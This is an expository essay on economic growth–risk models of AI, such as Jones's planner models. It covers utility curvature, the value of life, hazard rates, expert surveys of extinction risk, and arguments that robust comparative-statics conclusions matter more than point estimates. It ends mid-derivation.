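# Robust Conclusions and Point Estimates in Economic Models of AI Growth and Catastrophic Risk

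## Models that weigh AI growth against catastrophe

A growth–risk model is an economic model in which developing or using artificial intelligence raises consumption but also creates some chance of a catastrophe, usually human extinction. An imagined decision-maker, called the planner, chooses the course with the highest expected social welfare, which is the wellbeing of everyone alive, now and later, weighted by the chance that people survive to enjoy it. Economists use the planner to study what a society would choose if it could act as one person, without rivalry between firms and countries.

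The models differ mainly in what the planner gets to choose. In the simplest version, which comes from Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, the choice is how long to run the AI. Consumption per person starts at c₀ and grows at a rate g, so T years of AI bring it to c₀e^(gT). Each year also carries a chance λ of ending humanity, so the probability of surviving all T years is e^(−λT). More years make people richer if they live, and make it less likely that they live. The planner picks the T that maximises the product of the two:

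expected welfare = e^(−λT) × u(c₀e^(gT)), up to a constant,

where u(c) is the wellbeing, or utility, that a person draws from consumption c. A second version in the same paper turns the matter into a yes-or-no decision. The danger comes all at once, on the day of adoption, and the answer takes the form of a risk cutoff δ*, the highest one-time probability of catastrophe at which the planner would still go ahead. Other economists let the planner choose a date, waiting while society learns about the harms or makes the systems safer. Others again take AI as given and ask how much income to divert from consumption to safety.

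These models began with a 2016 paper by the Stanford economist Charles Jones, which argued that as people grow richer and life becomes more valuable to them, it may be right to slow down technologies that can kill. Leopold Aschenbrenner extended that argument to extinction in 2020, and Jones applied the approach to AI in the 2023 working paper, published the following year. Since then, Jones (2025) has studied safety spending in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, and Growiec and Prettner (2025) have compared welfare under several AI takeover scenarios in *The Economics of p(doom)*. Philip Trammell and Aschenbrenner have separated risk that comes with time from risk that comes with progress, and Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, has studied rules for slowing frontier AI when nobody knows how well safety research works.

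### Utility with and without a ceiling

A planner who gambles lives against riches has to know how much good extra consumption does for somebody who already has plenty. Nearly all of these models answer with a formula called CRRA utility (for "constant relative risk aversion"), in which one number, γ, sets how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ) if γ is not 1, and u(c) = ū + log c if γ = 1.

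The value of one more dollar to a person is proportional to c^(−γ), where c is the person's consumption and γ measures the curvature of utility. If consumption doubles, an extra dollar does half as much good as before when γ is 1, a quarter as much when γ is 2, and an eighth as much when γ is 3.

With today's consumption set to 1, one unit of utility is worth one year of today's consumption, valued at what an extra dollar is worth now, and the formula gives the figures below. Readers can use the last column to judge which γ matches their own preferences. It shows the largest permanent loss of income that a person with each γ would risk on tails in a coin toss that doubles their income for life on heads.

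| γ | Gain from a first doubling of consumption | Gain from a second doubling | Gain from unlimited consumption | Largest loss worth risking on the coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 | no limit | 50% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 33% |
| 3 | 0.38 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 24% |

With log utility (γ = 1), every doubling of consumption adds the same 0.69 to utility, so utility can grow without limit. With γ = 2, the first doubling adds a half, the second a quarter and the third an eighth, and the gains from endless doubling sum to 1. Utility therefore has a ceiling, and the first doubling covers half the distance to it. Any γ above 1 implies a ceiling, which is lower the higher γ is.

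The models need the constant ū because they assign death a utility of zero. When γ is above 1, the term c^(1−γ)/(1−γ) is negative at every level of consumption, so without a positive constant the planner would always rank death above life. Adding ū fixes this, but it also sets an upper limit on utility, because the negative term shrinks towards zero as consumption grows. For example, if γ = 2, today's consumption is normalized to 1, and a year of life today is worth 6 units, then ū must be 7, and even unlimited consumption would raise the value of a year of life only from 6 to 7.

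### What a year of life is worth

Jones bases that figure of 6 on how people behave towards small risks. If 10,000 people each pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they pay $10 million and can expect to save one life. The amount paid per life saved is called the value of a statistical life, and US government agencies use values of around $10 million or more when they judge safety rules. In Jones's spending paper, a value of $10 million implies that the average American should be willing to pay $100,000, more than a year's GDP per person, to avoid a 1% risk of death.

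To get from a life to a year of life, Jones spreads the $10 million over the 40 years that a 40-year-old might still have, which gives $250,000 a year. He divides by consumption per person, about $40,000, and arrives at roughly 6. A year of life is worth six years' consumption. In symbols,

v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) × c),

where u′(c) is the value of an extra dollar. The numerator is everything a year of life gives, and the denominator converts it into years of consumption.

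Even this input, the best documented of them, depends on accounting choices. The 2025 paper keeps the $10 million value of life but puts consumption per person at $56,000, which makes a remaining life worth about 180 years of consumption. Spread over 40 years, each year of life is then worth 4.5 years of consumption instead of 6. In the same paper, Jones also lets the value of life vary by half in either direction.

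In the growth–risk models, how fast v(c) rises with consumption matters more than its level. With γ = 1, doubling everyone's consumption raises v(c) from 6 to about 6.7. The same doubling raises it to 13 with γ = 2 and to more than 25 with γ = 3. Richer people have more to lose by dying and less to gain from another dollar, and both effects grow very quickly with consumption when γ is high.

### Counting risk and counting the future

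People quote the danger from AI either as a hazard or as a one-time or cumulative probability, and the two are easy to confuse. A hazard, written λ, is the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, given that it has not happened yet. A one-time or cumulative probability covers a whole event or period. Hazards add up over time to a total H, and the probability of catastrophe is then 1 − e^(−H). A hazard of 1% a year for 40 years gives H = 0.4 and a probability of 33% rather than 40%, because the catastrophe can happen only once. At 2% a year, the probability is 55%. In Gan's monthly example, 1% a month for a year gives about 11%.

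The effect of delay also depends on where the risk comes from. State risk accumulates with time spent at a given level of technology, because a running system has new chances to go wrong every month. Transition risk, which Gan calls step hazard, comes from moving up a level, as when a company trains a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. Suppose that living with powerful AI carries a 1% risk of catastrophe a year, and that the steps needed to reach some higher level carry a combined risk of 5%. Taking those steps over ten years instead of five roughly doubles the state risk, from about 5% to about 10%, but leaves the transition risk at 5%. A pause postpones new transition risk, but state risk keeps accumulating.

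In Jones's first model, λ could represent either the risk from each year of AI use or transition risk, because growth is fixed and each year of use therefore brings a fixed amount of progress. His adoption model includes only transition risk.

The last ingredient is the weight on the future. Planners in these models mark down later welfare at a rate ρ, for no other reason than that it comes later. Births, at a rate b, add people who will enjoy the future, and deaths, at a rate m, remove them. The effective discount rate combines the three:

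D = ρ − b + m.

Jones sets ρ − b at 1% and m at 1%, so D is 2%. A steady stream of wellbeing is then worth 1/D, or 50, times its annual value. He also tries ρ − b = −0.45%, which lowers D to 0.55% and raises the multiple to about 180. Extinction destroys the whole stream, so the loss is more than three times as large in the second case, solely because the planner gives more weight to people who come later. His 2025 spending model gives future generations no weight.

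### How far apart the inputs are

The most-cited figures on the probability of catastrophe come from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed researchers who publish at the main machine-learning conferences since 2016 and published its fourth round in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business outlet Portfolio, the median researcher gave a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The mean was 18.3%. Across three wordings of the question combined, 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more.

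Those numbers need careful interpretation. AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024, well before the events of 2026. About one in ten of the researchers it invited replied, and it expects its sample to underrepresent staff of the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which it draws names. The outcome in question also includes disempowerment, which models that count only deaths leave out. The wording of the question seems to matter less than who answers it. In the 2023 round, differently phrased questions gave medians of 5%, with one at 10%, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 50.5% for a Harvard audience given a slightly altered version of the question, compared with 16.2% among the researchers of 2023. Neither group is a random sample, since the audience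 chose to attend an evening on AI risk and the researchers chose to answer a long e-mail survey about it.

Opinion may also have shifted since the AI Impacts survey, in which 34% of respondents preferred a slower pace and 34% a faster one. In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in a newer survey favour slowing or stopping frontier development. The two surveys differ in sample and question, so the comparison is only weak evidence of a shift.

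Forecasters' estimates are somewhat lower. According to Growiec and Prettner, the average forecast on Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, was a 9% chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 as of February 2025, with AI responsible for about 8 of the 9 percentage points. They caution that forecasters lose nothing by being too optimistic on this question, because nobody would collect points after such a catastrophe.

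Individual estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe range from nearly 0% to nearly 100%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists the computer scientists Yann LeCun at below 0.01% and Roman Yampolskiy at 99.9%. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 50%. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at the AI company Anthropic, gives a figure of more than 10% within the next decade, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Some of these estimates refer to literal extinction and others to a collapse of civilisation, as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes, and there is no scientific method for determining the probability of either.

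*How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, gives a worked example in which AI goes from fully automating software engineering to outclassing top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed this takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of irreversible AI takeover. The group says it is highly uncertain and offers the figures "for the sake of example". Gan fits his full-speed benchmark to the 75%. He is open about using the group's judgments in place of estimated parameters, but a reader who sees the number only in a calibration could easily mistake it for a measurement. Jones likewise calls the hazards of 1% and 2% a year in his first model "completely made up".

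Because the estimates cover such different periods, the bare percentages are misleading when set side by side. Converting them into average hazards makes them easier to compare:

| Estimate | Outcome | Period | Probability | Average hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones, baseline of the spending model | extinction | 10 years | 1% | 0.1% a year |
| Metaculus, in Growiec and Prettner | extinction or near-extinction through AI | 2025 to 2100 | about 8% | 0.1% a year |
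| Jones, first AI model | extinction | each year of use | 1% or 2% | 1% or 2% a year |
| Hubinger, in L.A. Times | extinction | 10 years | above 10% | above 1% a year |
| AI Futures Project, worked example | irreversible takeover | 18 months | 75% | 7.7% a month, or 92% a year |

The hazard in the last row is more than 800 times the hazard in the first two. Part of that gap is an artefact, because averaging over 75 years smooths out a danger that may fall almost entirely within two or three of those years, and because takeover is a wider category than extinction. Still, a modeller who needs a value for λ has no better estimates to choose from. The table omits the AI Impacts median because the survey question sets no end date.

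Growth under advanced AI is nearly as uncertain. Income per person in the United States has grown at about 2% a year for 150 years, doubling every 35 years. Many economists expect AI to leave that rate roughly unchanged. Growiec and Prettner describe a middle camp, in which economists are prominent, that considers talk of a growth explosion hugely exaggerated. Jones assumes 10% a year, a doubling every seven years, and says that he is giving AI the benefit of the doubt. Over forty years, that rate multiplies consumption by 55, whereas 2% growth slightly more than doubles it. In 2024, SIEPR's *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an account of his work from Stanford's economic policy institute, called 10% one of the most optimistic forecasts, but it is no longer the highest. Growiec and Prettner argue that once machines can do all the work, output could grow as fast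 as the stock of computing power, historically 20–30% a year, provided that energy and other physical inputs keep up. The AI Futures Project goes further in its policy scenario "AI 2040", where the economy grows by about 100% a year by 2035, according to ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略*, a report in the Japanese trade press.

A modeller cannot choose the growth rate and the hazard independently. Jones points out that an AI able to raise growth to 10% or 30% a year is also the AI most likely to be dangerous, so high growth and a high hazard probably go together. A model that pairs explosive growth with a tiny hazard, or ordinary growth with a large one, may describe a world that could not exist.

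The range for γ looks modest by comparison. Jones uses values of about 1, 2 and 3, following a large literature in macroeconomics that works with γ at 1 or above. He also argues for going above 1 because at 1 or below a planner would accept almost any risk of extinction in return for unlimited consumption, which he finds unappealing. That argument is respectable, but it chooses an input by looking at the output. In the 2025 spending paper he draws the size of the risk, the value of life and the effectiveness of spending at random from wide ranges, but keeps γ fixed at 2. The coin toss offers a rough check on these values. Someone who would stake at most half their income for an even chance of doubling it has a γ of 1, and someone who would stake at most a third has a γ of 2. Neither answer is absurd, but a factor of two in γ affects the results more than a factor of two in most other inputs,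 because utility has a ceiling only when γ is above 1, which is the bottom of the range.

In Jones's first model, with log utility, raising the hazard from 1% to 2% a year changes the planner's best choice from forty years of AI to none. Both hazards are well within the range of expert opinion. Jones disclaims any exact answer because it would depend on parameters nobody can determine precisely. Since the inputs to such a model range over a factor of ten or more, and its point estimate, the single number it gives as an answer, varies widely with them, it is fair to ask which of its conclusions can be trusted.

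## What can be concluded when the inputs are uncertain

In his conclusion, Jones describes his models as a way to study how the answer changes when he sets up the problem differently. On this view, a growth–risk model is useful for its comparative statics, meaning how the planner's best choice changes when one input changes and stated others stay fixed. For example, the planner switches from forty years of AI to none when the hazard rises. A reader can conclude that a higher hazard shortens the time the planner runs AI, and that this time is extremely sensitive to the hazard, without believing that forty years was the right length.

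Energy economists took the same position decades earlier. *Modeling for insights, not numbers* (Huntington, Weyant and Sweeney, 1982) reported that many people already thought policy models should supply insight rather than precise-looking projections. People who studied energy policymaking had noticed that a preoccupation with detailed numerical results reduced the influence of large computer models on important decisions.

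### The case against point estimates

The econometrician Charles Manski makes the most general version of the case in *Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude* (2011). He starts from what he calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility, which is that a conclusion becomes less credible as the assumptions behind it get stronger. An analyst can always get a more precise answer from the same data by assuming more. Jones, for example, has to assume very little to conclude that danger is a reason to use AI for less time, but to conclude that the right time is forty years, he has to assume 10% growth, a 1% hazard, log utility and a value of 6 for a year of life.

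Manski's main example is the US Congressional Budget Office, which estimates what proposed laws would cost. In March 2010 it told Congress that the proposed health care reform would reduce federal deficits by $138 billion over ten years. Its twenty-five-page letter gave no measure of uncertainty for this figure. For the following decade, it gave only a broad range, between a quarter and a half of one percent of GDP. Manski points out that the first ten years are uncertain too. He also quotes the economist Alan Auerbach, who thought that for many estimates of tax changes an honest analyst could report half or twice the official number.

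According to Manski, analysts give point estimates despite uncertainty because their clients reward it. He repeats a story, perhaps apocryphal, in which an economist offers President Lyndon Johnson a likely range and Johnson replies, "Ranges are for cattle. Give me a number." A fellow econometrician told Manski in 1988 that "the client needs a point". Manski thinks this underrates clients, since most ordinary people give sensible probabilities when researchers ask for them. He recommends reporting intervals, or showing which conclusions follow from which assumptions so that readers can judge how credible each set of assumptions is. In *The lure of incredible certitude*, Manski (2019) examined possible excuses for false precision and concluded that they have, at most, some appeal in limited contexts.

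Robert Pindyck, an economist at MIT, made a similar criticism of integrated assessment models, which combine models of the climate and the economy. Governments use them to estimate the social cost of carbon, the harm in dollars from emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide. *Climate Change Policy* (Pindyck, 2013) argued that these models give an illusion of precision and that a modeller can get almost any result from them. William Nordhaus's model gave a cost of about $11 a ton in 2011, while Nicholas Stern's analysis gave more than $200, mostly because their discount rates differed. *The Use and Misuse of Models for Climate Policy* (Pindyck, 2015) added that the model is "almost a distraction", because choosing a discount rate largely determines the estimate.

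Pindyck's other complaint concerns the damage function, the equation that converts warming into lost income. Nordhaus used a formula with a squared term, but Pindyck saw no theory or data that favoured a square over a cube, and the two give very different losses at high temperatures. He did not object to modelling itself. He wrote that a model can be used to tell a logically coherent story even if it cannot supply the numerical details.

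Pindyck's complaint about inputs applies fully to growth–risk models, and the problem is probably worse for AI. Climate economists can at least observe the effects of small amounts of warming, while the hazard in a growth–risk model has no track record. His complaint about black boxes mostly does not apply. The models he criticizes contain many equations that outsiders struggle to check, whereas Jones's first model fits on one line.

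### Why decisions still need magnitudes

Defenders of climate models replied to Pindyck in the same journal symposium. Weyant (2017), in *Some Contributions of Integrated Assessment Models of Global Climate Change*, attributed the uncertainty more to gaps in scientific and economic knowledge than to flaws in the models. Metcalf and Stock (2017), in *Integrated Assessment Models and the Social Cost of Carbon*, argued that regulators who weigh a rule's costs against its benefits must put some value on a ton of carbon, and that leaving it out amounts to using a value of zero.

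American courts have ruled that uncertainty about the harm from carbon emissions does not justify leaving it out of the analysis. In 2006 the agency that sets fuel economy standards declined to value carbon emissions because the published estimates varied too much. A federal appeals court rejected this in 2008, holding that although there was a range of values, the value was "certainly not zero". In 2014 another court overturned a coal-mining lease in Colorado for much the same reason. But the agency's response to the 2008 ruling gives less support to the case for using numbers. It proposed $7 a ton, a poor estimate that averaged $14, a figure for global harm, with a low value of zero based on harm to the United States alone.

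Decisions about AI can also rest on unstated numbers. In Jones's first model, another year of AI is worth the danger only if the growth rate divided by the hazard exceeds the value of a year of life. With growth of 10% and a year of life worth 6, a planner who goes ahead is acting as though the hazard were below 10%/6, or about 1.7% a year, even if nobody has written that figure down.

Knowing the sign of each effect is also not enough when two inputs change together and their effects oppose each other. Suppose a new AI system doubles the growth rate and triples the hazard. The faster growth is a reason to use the system for longer, and the higher hazard is a reason to use it for less time. The planner has to know how large each effect is to decide between them.

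Despite his criticism of the big models, Pindyck wants to estimate the social cost of carbon. He would ask experts how likely climate change is to cut GDP by, say, 10%, 30% or 50%, and how far emissions would have to fall to prevent it. He would then divide the benefit of preventing those losses by the emissions reduction. He admits that the result still depends on the discount rate. Metcalf and Stock (2015), in *The Role of Integrated Assessment Models in Climate Policy*, compared five alternatives to the models, including expert judgment, and found that each failed several of their criteria, which included transparency and the ability to hold up in court.

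Pindyck did not think that doubtful numbers justify inaction. *Estimating the Social Cost of Carbon*, a commentary in Resources that accepted part of his critique, said that opponents of climate policy had misinterpreted his conclusions. According to an Independent Institute review of his later book, he stands by his verdict on the models and still wants governments to push hard to cut emissions, though he is unsure by how much.

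The two sides are partly talking about different decisions. An agency that must enter a dollar figure in a cost–benefit analysis needs more than whether the net benefit is positive or negative. A government deciding whether to permit a powerful AI system only needs to know which side of a threshold the risk is on. If every credible estimate of the hazard were below 1.7% a year, Jones's condition would favour going ahead, even without agreement on a best guess. The condition would not settle the decision if credible estimates ran from 1% to 2%, and a point estimate of 1.5% would only hide the fact that some of them exceed the threshold.

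### Six kinds of output

A model can produce several kinds of results that are more specific than the sign of an effect but less precise than a point estimate. The table gives one example of each kind from Jones's models and the inputs it requires.

| Output | Example | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | Run the AI for 40 years | Growth of 10%, hazard of 1%, γ = 1, a year of life worth 6 |
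| Threshold condition | Another year of AI is worthwhile only if g/λ is above v(c) | Stating it takes no numbers; applying it takes g, λ and v(c) |
| Bound | No rise in consumption justifies a one-time extinction risk above 14% | γ = 2 and a year of life worth 6 |
| Limit | As the effective discount rate D falls to zero, so does the risk cutoff for unlimited consumption | γ above 1, some growth without AI, no effect of AI on life expectancy |
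| Ordering of cases | The planner runs the AI longest with γ = 1, less long with γ = 2 and least with γ = 3 | A hazard low enough for the planner to start, with the value of a year of life today held at 6 |
| Sign | A higher hazard never lengthens the run | No numerical input |

The bound follows from the ceiling on utility. With γ = 2, a year of life gives 6 units of utility today and can never give more than 7, however much people consume. Suppose the planner can either have at least 6 units a year for certain or accept a risk δ of extinction for a future that gives at most 7 units a year. The risk can be worth taking only if (1 − δ) × 7 is at least 6, so δ cannot exceed one in seven. By the same reasoning, the maximum δ for other values is 1/(1 + (γ − 1)v), where v is the value of a year of life today.

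The 14% bound is looser than Jones's own estimate. He assumes 2% growth without AI and an effective discount rate of 2%, and gets a cutoff of about 7% for an AI that brings unlimited consumption. The bound needs neither assumption. It holds for any discount rate at which the sums are finite, and for any growth that AI might bring, provided that consumption would not fall without AI and that AI does not lengthen lives. By Manski's law, this weaker claim is more credible because it rests on fewer assumptions.

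### Why a direction can hold when a number does not

With log utility, Jones's first model has a short solution for the best length of run, T*:

T* = 1/λ − v/g,

or zero if that is negative. Here v is the value of a year of life today. With Jones's inputs this is 100 − 60, or 40 years. The next table repeats the calculation for other hazards, and for γ = 2.

| Hazard | Best run with γ = 1 | Best run with γ = 2 |
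|---|---|---|
| 0.5% a year | 140 years | 11 years |
| 1% a year | 40 years | 4.5 years |
| 1.5% a year | 7 years | 0.9 years |
| 2% a year | none | none |

No particular entry in the table is defensible, because nobody can measure the hazard to a tenth of a percentage point. With log utility, raising it from 0.5% to 0.6% shortens the best run by 33 years. But both columns fall as the hazard rises, and they would fall for any other growth rate or value of life until they reached zero, because the hazard λ enters the formula only through 1/λ. The size of the fall depends on the initial λ, so we need data to estimate it, even though we can determine the direction without any.

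This works because the model contains no opposing effect. The sign of an input's overall effect is fragile when the input has two opposite effects and the other inputs determine which is larger. A footnote in Pindyck's 2013 paper gives an example. If future generations will be richer, greater curvature makes their extra income less valuable, which is a reason to spend less on preventing warming. Greater curvature also means greater aversion to risk, which is a reason to spend more. He reports that in most models the first effect is larger unless curvature is extreme, above about 4. The sign is therefore worth reporting only with the curvature at which it changes.

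Uncertainty can call for either more cautious or more aggressive policy. Metcalf and Stock recall that William Brainard argued in 1967 that a central bank unsure how its policies work should act more cautiously. Marc Giannoni later built a model in which the best policy responds more aggressively under uncertainty, to guard against particularly bad outcomes. Reporting directions instead of point estimates may therefore not avoid the problems of point estimates, since even the direction can differ between models.

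### The mathematics of signs

Economists have a body of theory for working out when a direction is safe. It began with Paul Samuelson, who in the 1940s developed what he called a qualitative calculus. Let M(T, θ) be the net gain from running AI a little longer, when it has already run for T years and some input has the value θ. At the best T, this marginal gain is zero. If it were positive the planner would carry on, and if it were negative the planner would have stopped earlier. Now raise θ slightly. T has to adjust until the marginal gain is zero again, and so

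change in T* per unit of θ = −(effect of θ on M) / (effect of T on M).

At a maximum, the marginal gain must be falling as T rises, so the denominator is negative. The two minus signs cancel, and T* moves in the same direction that θ moves the marginal gain. An economist who knows only that direction can tell whether T* rises or falls without estimating any magnitudes.

Samuelson's method assumes smooth curves and small changes, and it follows a single peak. These limits matter for AI because a planner choosing whether to stop altogether is considering a large change, and the benefits of AI may come in lumps. *Monotone Comparative Statics* (Milgrom and Shannon, 1994) drops these restrictions and gives the necessary and sufficient condition for the best choice to move in only one direction as the input rises. For a single choice such as T, the condition is roughly that if a longer run beats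 a shorter one at a low value of the input, it must still beat it at a high value. A simpler condition guarantees this. If a higher input raises the net gain from doing more at every level, the best choice rises or stays the same.

The hazard in Jones's first model shows how little the argument needs. His planner maximises the chance of survival, e^(−λT), times the utility of whatever consumption T years of AI have produced. Taking logarithms does not change which T is best, and it turns the product into

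w(T) − λT,

where w(T) is the logarithm of that utility. Suppose T₁ is the planner's best choice at a low hazard λ₁, and T₂ is the best choice at a higher hazard λ₂. Then each must do at least as well as the other at its own hazard:

w(T₁) − λ₁T₁ ≥ w(T₂) − λ₁T₂

w(T₂) − λ₂T₂ ≥ w(T₁) − λ₂T₁

Adding the two lines and cancelling leaves

(λ₂ − λ₁)(T₁ − T₂) ≥ 0.

Since λ₂ is larger than λ₁, T₁ must be at least as long as T₂, so a higher hazard never leads the planner to run the AI for longer.

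The benefits of AI enter only through w, which has cancelled out, so the result holds whether growth is steady, explosive or irregular, and whether or not utility has a ceiling. The proof requires only that life is better than death, so that the logarithm exists. *Comparing Optima* (Milgrom 1994) shows more generally that when a decision-maker trades a benefit against a cost, many conclusions derived from a convenient benefit function are true for every other benefit function. For instance, a conclusion about how a risk-averse investor behaves when expected returns follow a straight line still holds when they follow a curve. Similarly, Jones's simplifying assumption of a constant 10% growth rate does not affect this particular sign.

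Other assumptions are critical to a conclusion, and *Comparing Equilibria* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1994) offers a formal way to identify them. In the proof above, the critical assumption is that the hazard enters through the term λT, so a higher hazard counts equally against every additional year. Later papers weaken the conditions needed for this kind of result. *Comparative Statics, Informativeness, and the Interval Dominance Order* (Quah and Strulovici) gives a less demanding condition that is useful for problems about when to stop, such as the one Jones's planner solves. *A Comment on "Monotone Comparative Statics"* (Amir and Rietzke, 2025) relaxes the requirements further for comparisons between only two cases, such as two hazards, when no result is needed for the values in between.

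### What words would miss

One complaint about Jones's paper is that it uses algebra to make a point he could have made just as well in words, which is that people who do not care much about enormous wealth will not risk much to get it. According to this complaint, the formulas add nothing because so many of the important coefficients are unknown or are matters of opinion.

This is fair for some results, since nobody needs a model to believe that danger is a reason for caution. But another claim sounds just as obvious, that the faster AI makes the economy grow, the longer it is worth running and the more total risk it is worth taking. The table below tests that claim in Jones's first model, with a hazard of 1% a year.

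| Growth with AI | Best run and total risk, γ = 1 | Best run and total risk, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% a year | 40 years, 33% | 4.5 years, 4.4% |
| 20% a year | 70 years, 50% | 5.5 years, 5.3% |
| 30% a year | 80 years, 55% | 5.0 years, 4.8% |
| 100% a year | 94 years, 61% | 2.7 years, 2.6% |

With log utility, the claim is true throughout. With γ = 2, it is true only for growth up to about 17% a year. Above that rate, faster growth makes the planner stop sooner and accept less risk. Growiec and Prettner's range of 20–30% is above that rate.

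Faster growth affects the planner's decision in two ways. Each year of AI raises income by a larger percentage, which is a reason to continue. But by any given year people are also richer, so they have more to lose and benefit less from the next gain. With log utility, the value of a year of life rises slowly, and the first effect always outweighs the second. With γ = 2, that value rises in step with income, and the second effect eventually outweighs the first.

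The planner's target for income rises with growth under any utility function. Faster growth means reaching any given income in fewer years, and so with less risk, which satisfies the condition for a robust sign. With γ = 2, the target rises from 1.6 times today's consumption at 10% growth to 14 times at 100% growth, and the AI reaches the higher target in less time. Jones's sign is robust because he states it for consumption, not for years. A summary of his paper could easily restate the result in terms of years, which would make it false.

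Jones himself reports another such reversal. Placing more weight on the future makes his planner less willing to gamble on unlimited consumption, but if AI also lengthens lives, the same change can make the planner far more willing.

### Three tests for a conclusion

These examples suggest three ways in which a result can fail, and a test for each.

The inputs test consists of varying the inputs over their plausible ranges. Economists usually vary one input at a time from a baseline, and the results can depend heavily on that baseline. In Jones's figures, if the baseline hazard is 2% a year, raising the curvature parameter γ from 1 to 2 and then to 3 has no effect, because the planner never starts the AI. A sensitivity table built on that baseline would list curvature as irrelevant. If the baseline hazard is 1%, the same change cuts the optimal time to run the AI from 40 years to 4.5 and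 then to 2.4, and curvature looks like the most important input in the model.

Global sensitivity analysis avoids this by varying all the inputs together across the whole range of combinations. To produce a point estimate, the analyst normally has to say how likely each combination is, and Pindyck objects that nobody knows the right probabilities. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of the climate literature, describes increasingly powerful methods for computing with uncertain inputs, but faster computation does not supply the missing probabilities. The sign of a result is easier to check than its size. The analyst searches the plausible combinations for one that reverses the sign, and finding one shows that the sign is not robust, whatever that combination's probability. The useful result is then the boundary between the combinations that preserve the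 sign and those that don't.

**The form test** is to change the model's equations and the quantities the modeller holds fixed. Replacing log utility with γ = 2 reversed the effect of faster growth on the length of the run. Assumptions about what stays fixed are easier to overlook. The claim that faster growth raises the planner's income target assumes that the hazard stays the same, although Jones thinks that an AI capable of very fast growth is also more likely to be dangerous. If the hazard rises in proportion to growth, the ratio g/λ does not change and neither does the target. If the hazard rises more than in proportion, the target falls. So whether faster growth justifies more AI depends on how the hazard changes with growth, which people tend to leave out.

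**The structure test** changes the model's assumptions about when the danger arises, what choices the planner has, or whether there is a single planner at all. Even the sign of the hazard's effect, which passed the other tests easily, can fail this one. For example, one AI might have a hazard of 1% a year, while another has a 4% chance of causing extinction on the day it starts and a hazard of 0.5% a year afterwards. The second AI is more dangerous over any run shorter than about eight years. Yet with γ = 2 and 10% growth, the planner would run it for 11 years, against 4.5 years for the first. This is because the 4% risk has passed once the AI is running, and only future risk affects the decision to stop. Jones's model measures danger with a single number, but this example needs two, the initial risk and the annual hazard. Agreement among several models would not reveal this problem if they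 all assumed that the danger arises at the same time.

Even a result that passes all three tests has been shown to hold only under the alternatives that someone thought to try. Reporting the result therefore includes listing those alternatives, because "robust" means little without them.

### A conclusion that depends on a tail

A conclusion without numbers still depends on assumptions. The best-known cautionary example is from climate economics, Martin Weitzman's 2009 "dismal theorem". Its qualitative conclusion is that, under certain conditions, society should be willing to pay an unlimited amount to guard against the worst outcomes, because the expected value of having one more dollar in the future is infinite.

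Let consumption in some future be e^(−x) times today's, so that a larger x means a worse catastrophe. With CRRA utility, an extra dollar is then worth e^(γx) times what it is worth now. If γ = 2, each additional unit of x multiplies the value of a dollar by 7.4. The expected value of an extra dollar is finite only if, as x increases, the probability of such outcomes falls faster than the dollar's value rises.

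If x follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the probability density falls by a factor of about 36,000 between x = 10 and x = 11. This more than offsets the 7.4-fold increase over the same interval, so extreme outcomes add almost nothing to the total. If the distribution instead has a fat tail, the density might fall only with the fourth power of x. It then drops by about a third over that interval, and the contribution to the total grows fivefold. Each further step adds more than the last, so the sum has no limit. Weitzman argued that fat tails arise naturally because people estimate how variable the climate is from a limited number of observations, and their uncertainty about the spread thickens the tail.

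The theorem does very well on the inputs test, because it holds for any positive γ and no finite amount of data overturns it. It does much worse on the form test. At x = 10, consumption is less than a twenty-thousandth of today's, and no observation of any economy or climate could show whether the probability of such an outcome shrinks like a bell curve or like a power. Two distributions can agree closely wherever there are data, yet one can imply a finite total and the other an infinite one. The choice of distribution matters even when the totals are finite. Pindyck compared three plausible distributions for future warming with the same mean and variance, and found that they implied very different amounts that people should pay to prevent it.

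The theorem also assumes that the value of a dollar rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. Metcalf and Stock accept that the theorem's details are sensitive to such assumptions, but they think a more modest version holds: risk-averse people should be willing to pay a potentially large sum for insurance against catastrophe. That seems right, and it supports paying for insurance without implying that the sum should be infinite.

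The dismal theorem in this form does not apply to Jones's planner. Extinction has a utility of zero, so with a positive effective discount rate the planner can lose only a finite amount. But the same kind of problem arises with very large gains. The planner's willingness to risk almost anything for unlimited consumption ends as soon as γ is even slightly above 1. This difference depends on whether utility has a ceiling at levels of consumption far beyond any that people have known, and studies of what people pay for safety at today's incomes cannot settle that.

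## Curvature of utility and the risk worth taking

The planner's willingness to take risks depends heavily on the curvature of utility, γ, in both Jones's first model and his adoption model. The size of this effect depends on inputs that nobody knows well, but its direction follows from how people value their lives as they get richer.

### When the planner stops

Suppose the AI has already raised consumption per person to c. Running it for another year brings a probability λ of losing everything, which costs λ × u(c) in expected utility. If people survive the year, consumption rises by a fraction g, which adds g × c × u′(c). The planner continues as long as the gain exceeds the loss and stops when they are equal. Dividing both by u′(c) × c gives the stopping rule

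v(c*) = g/λ,

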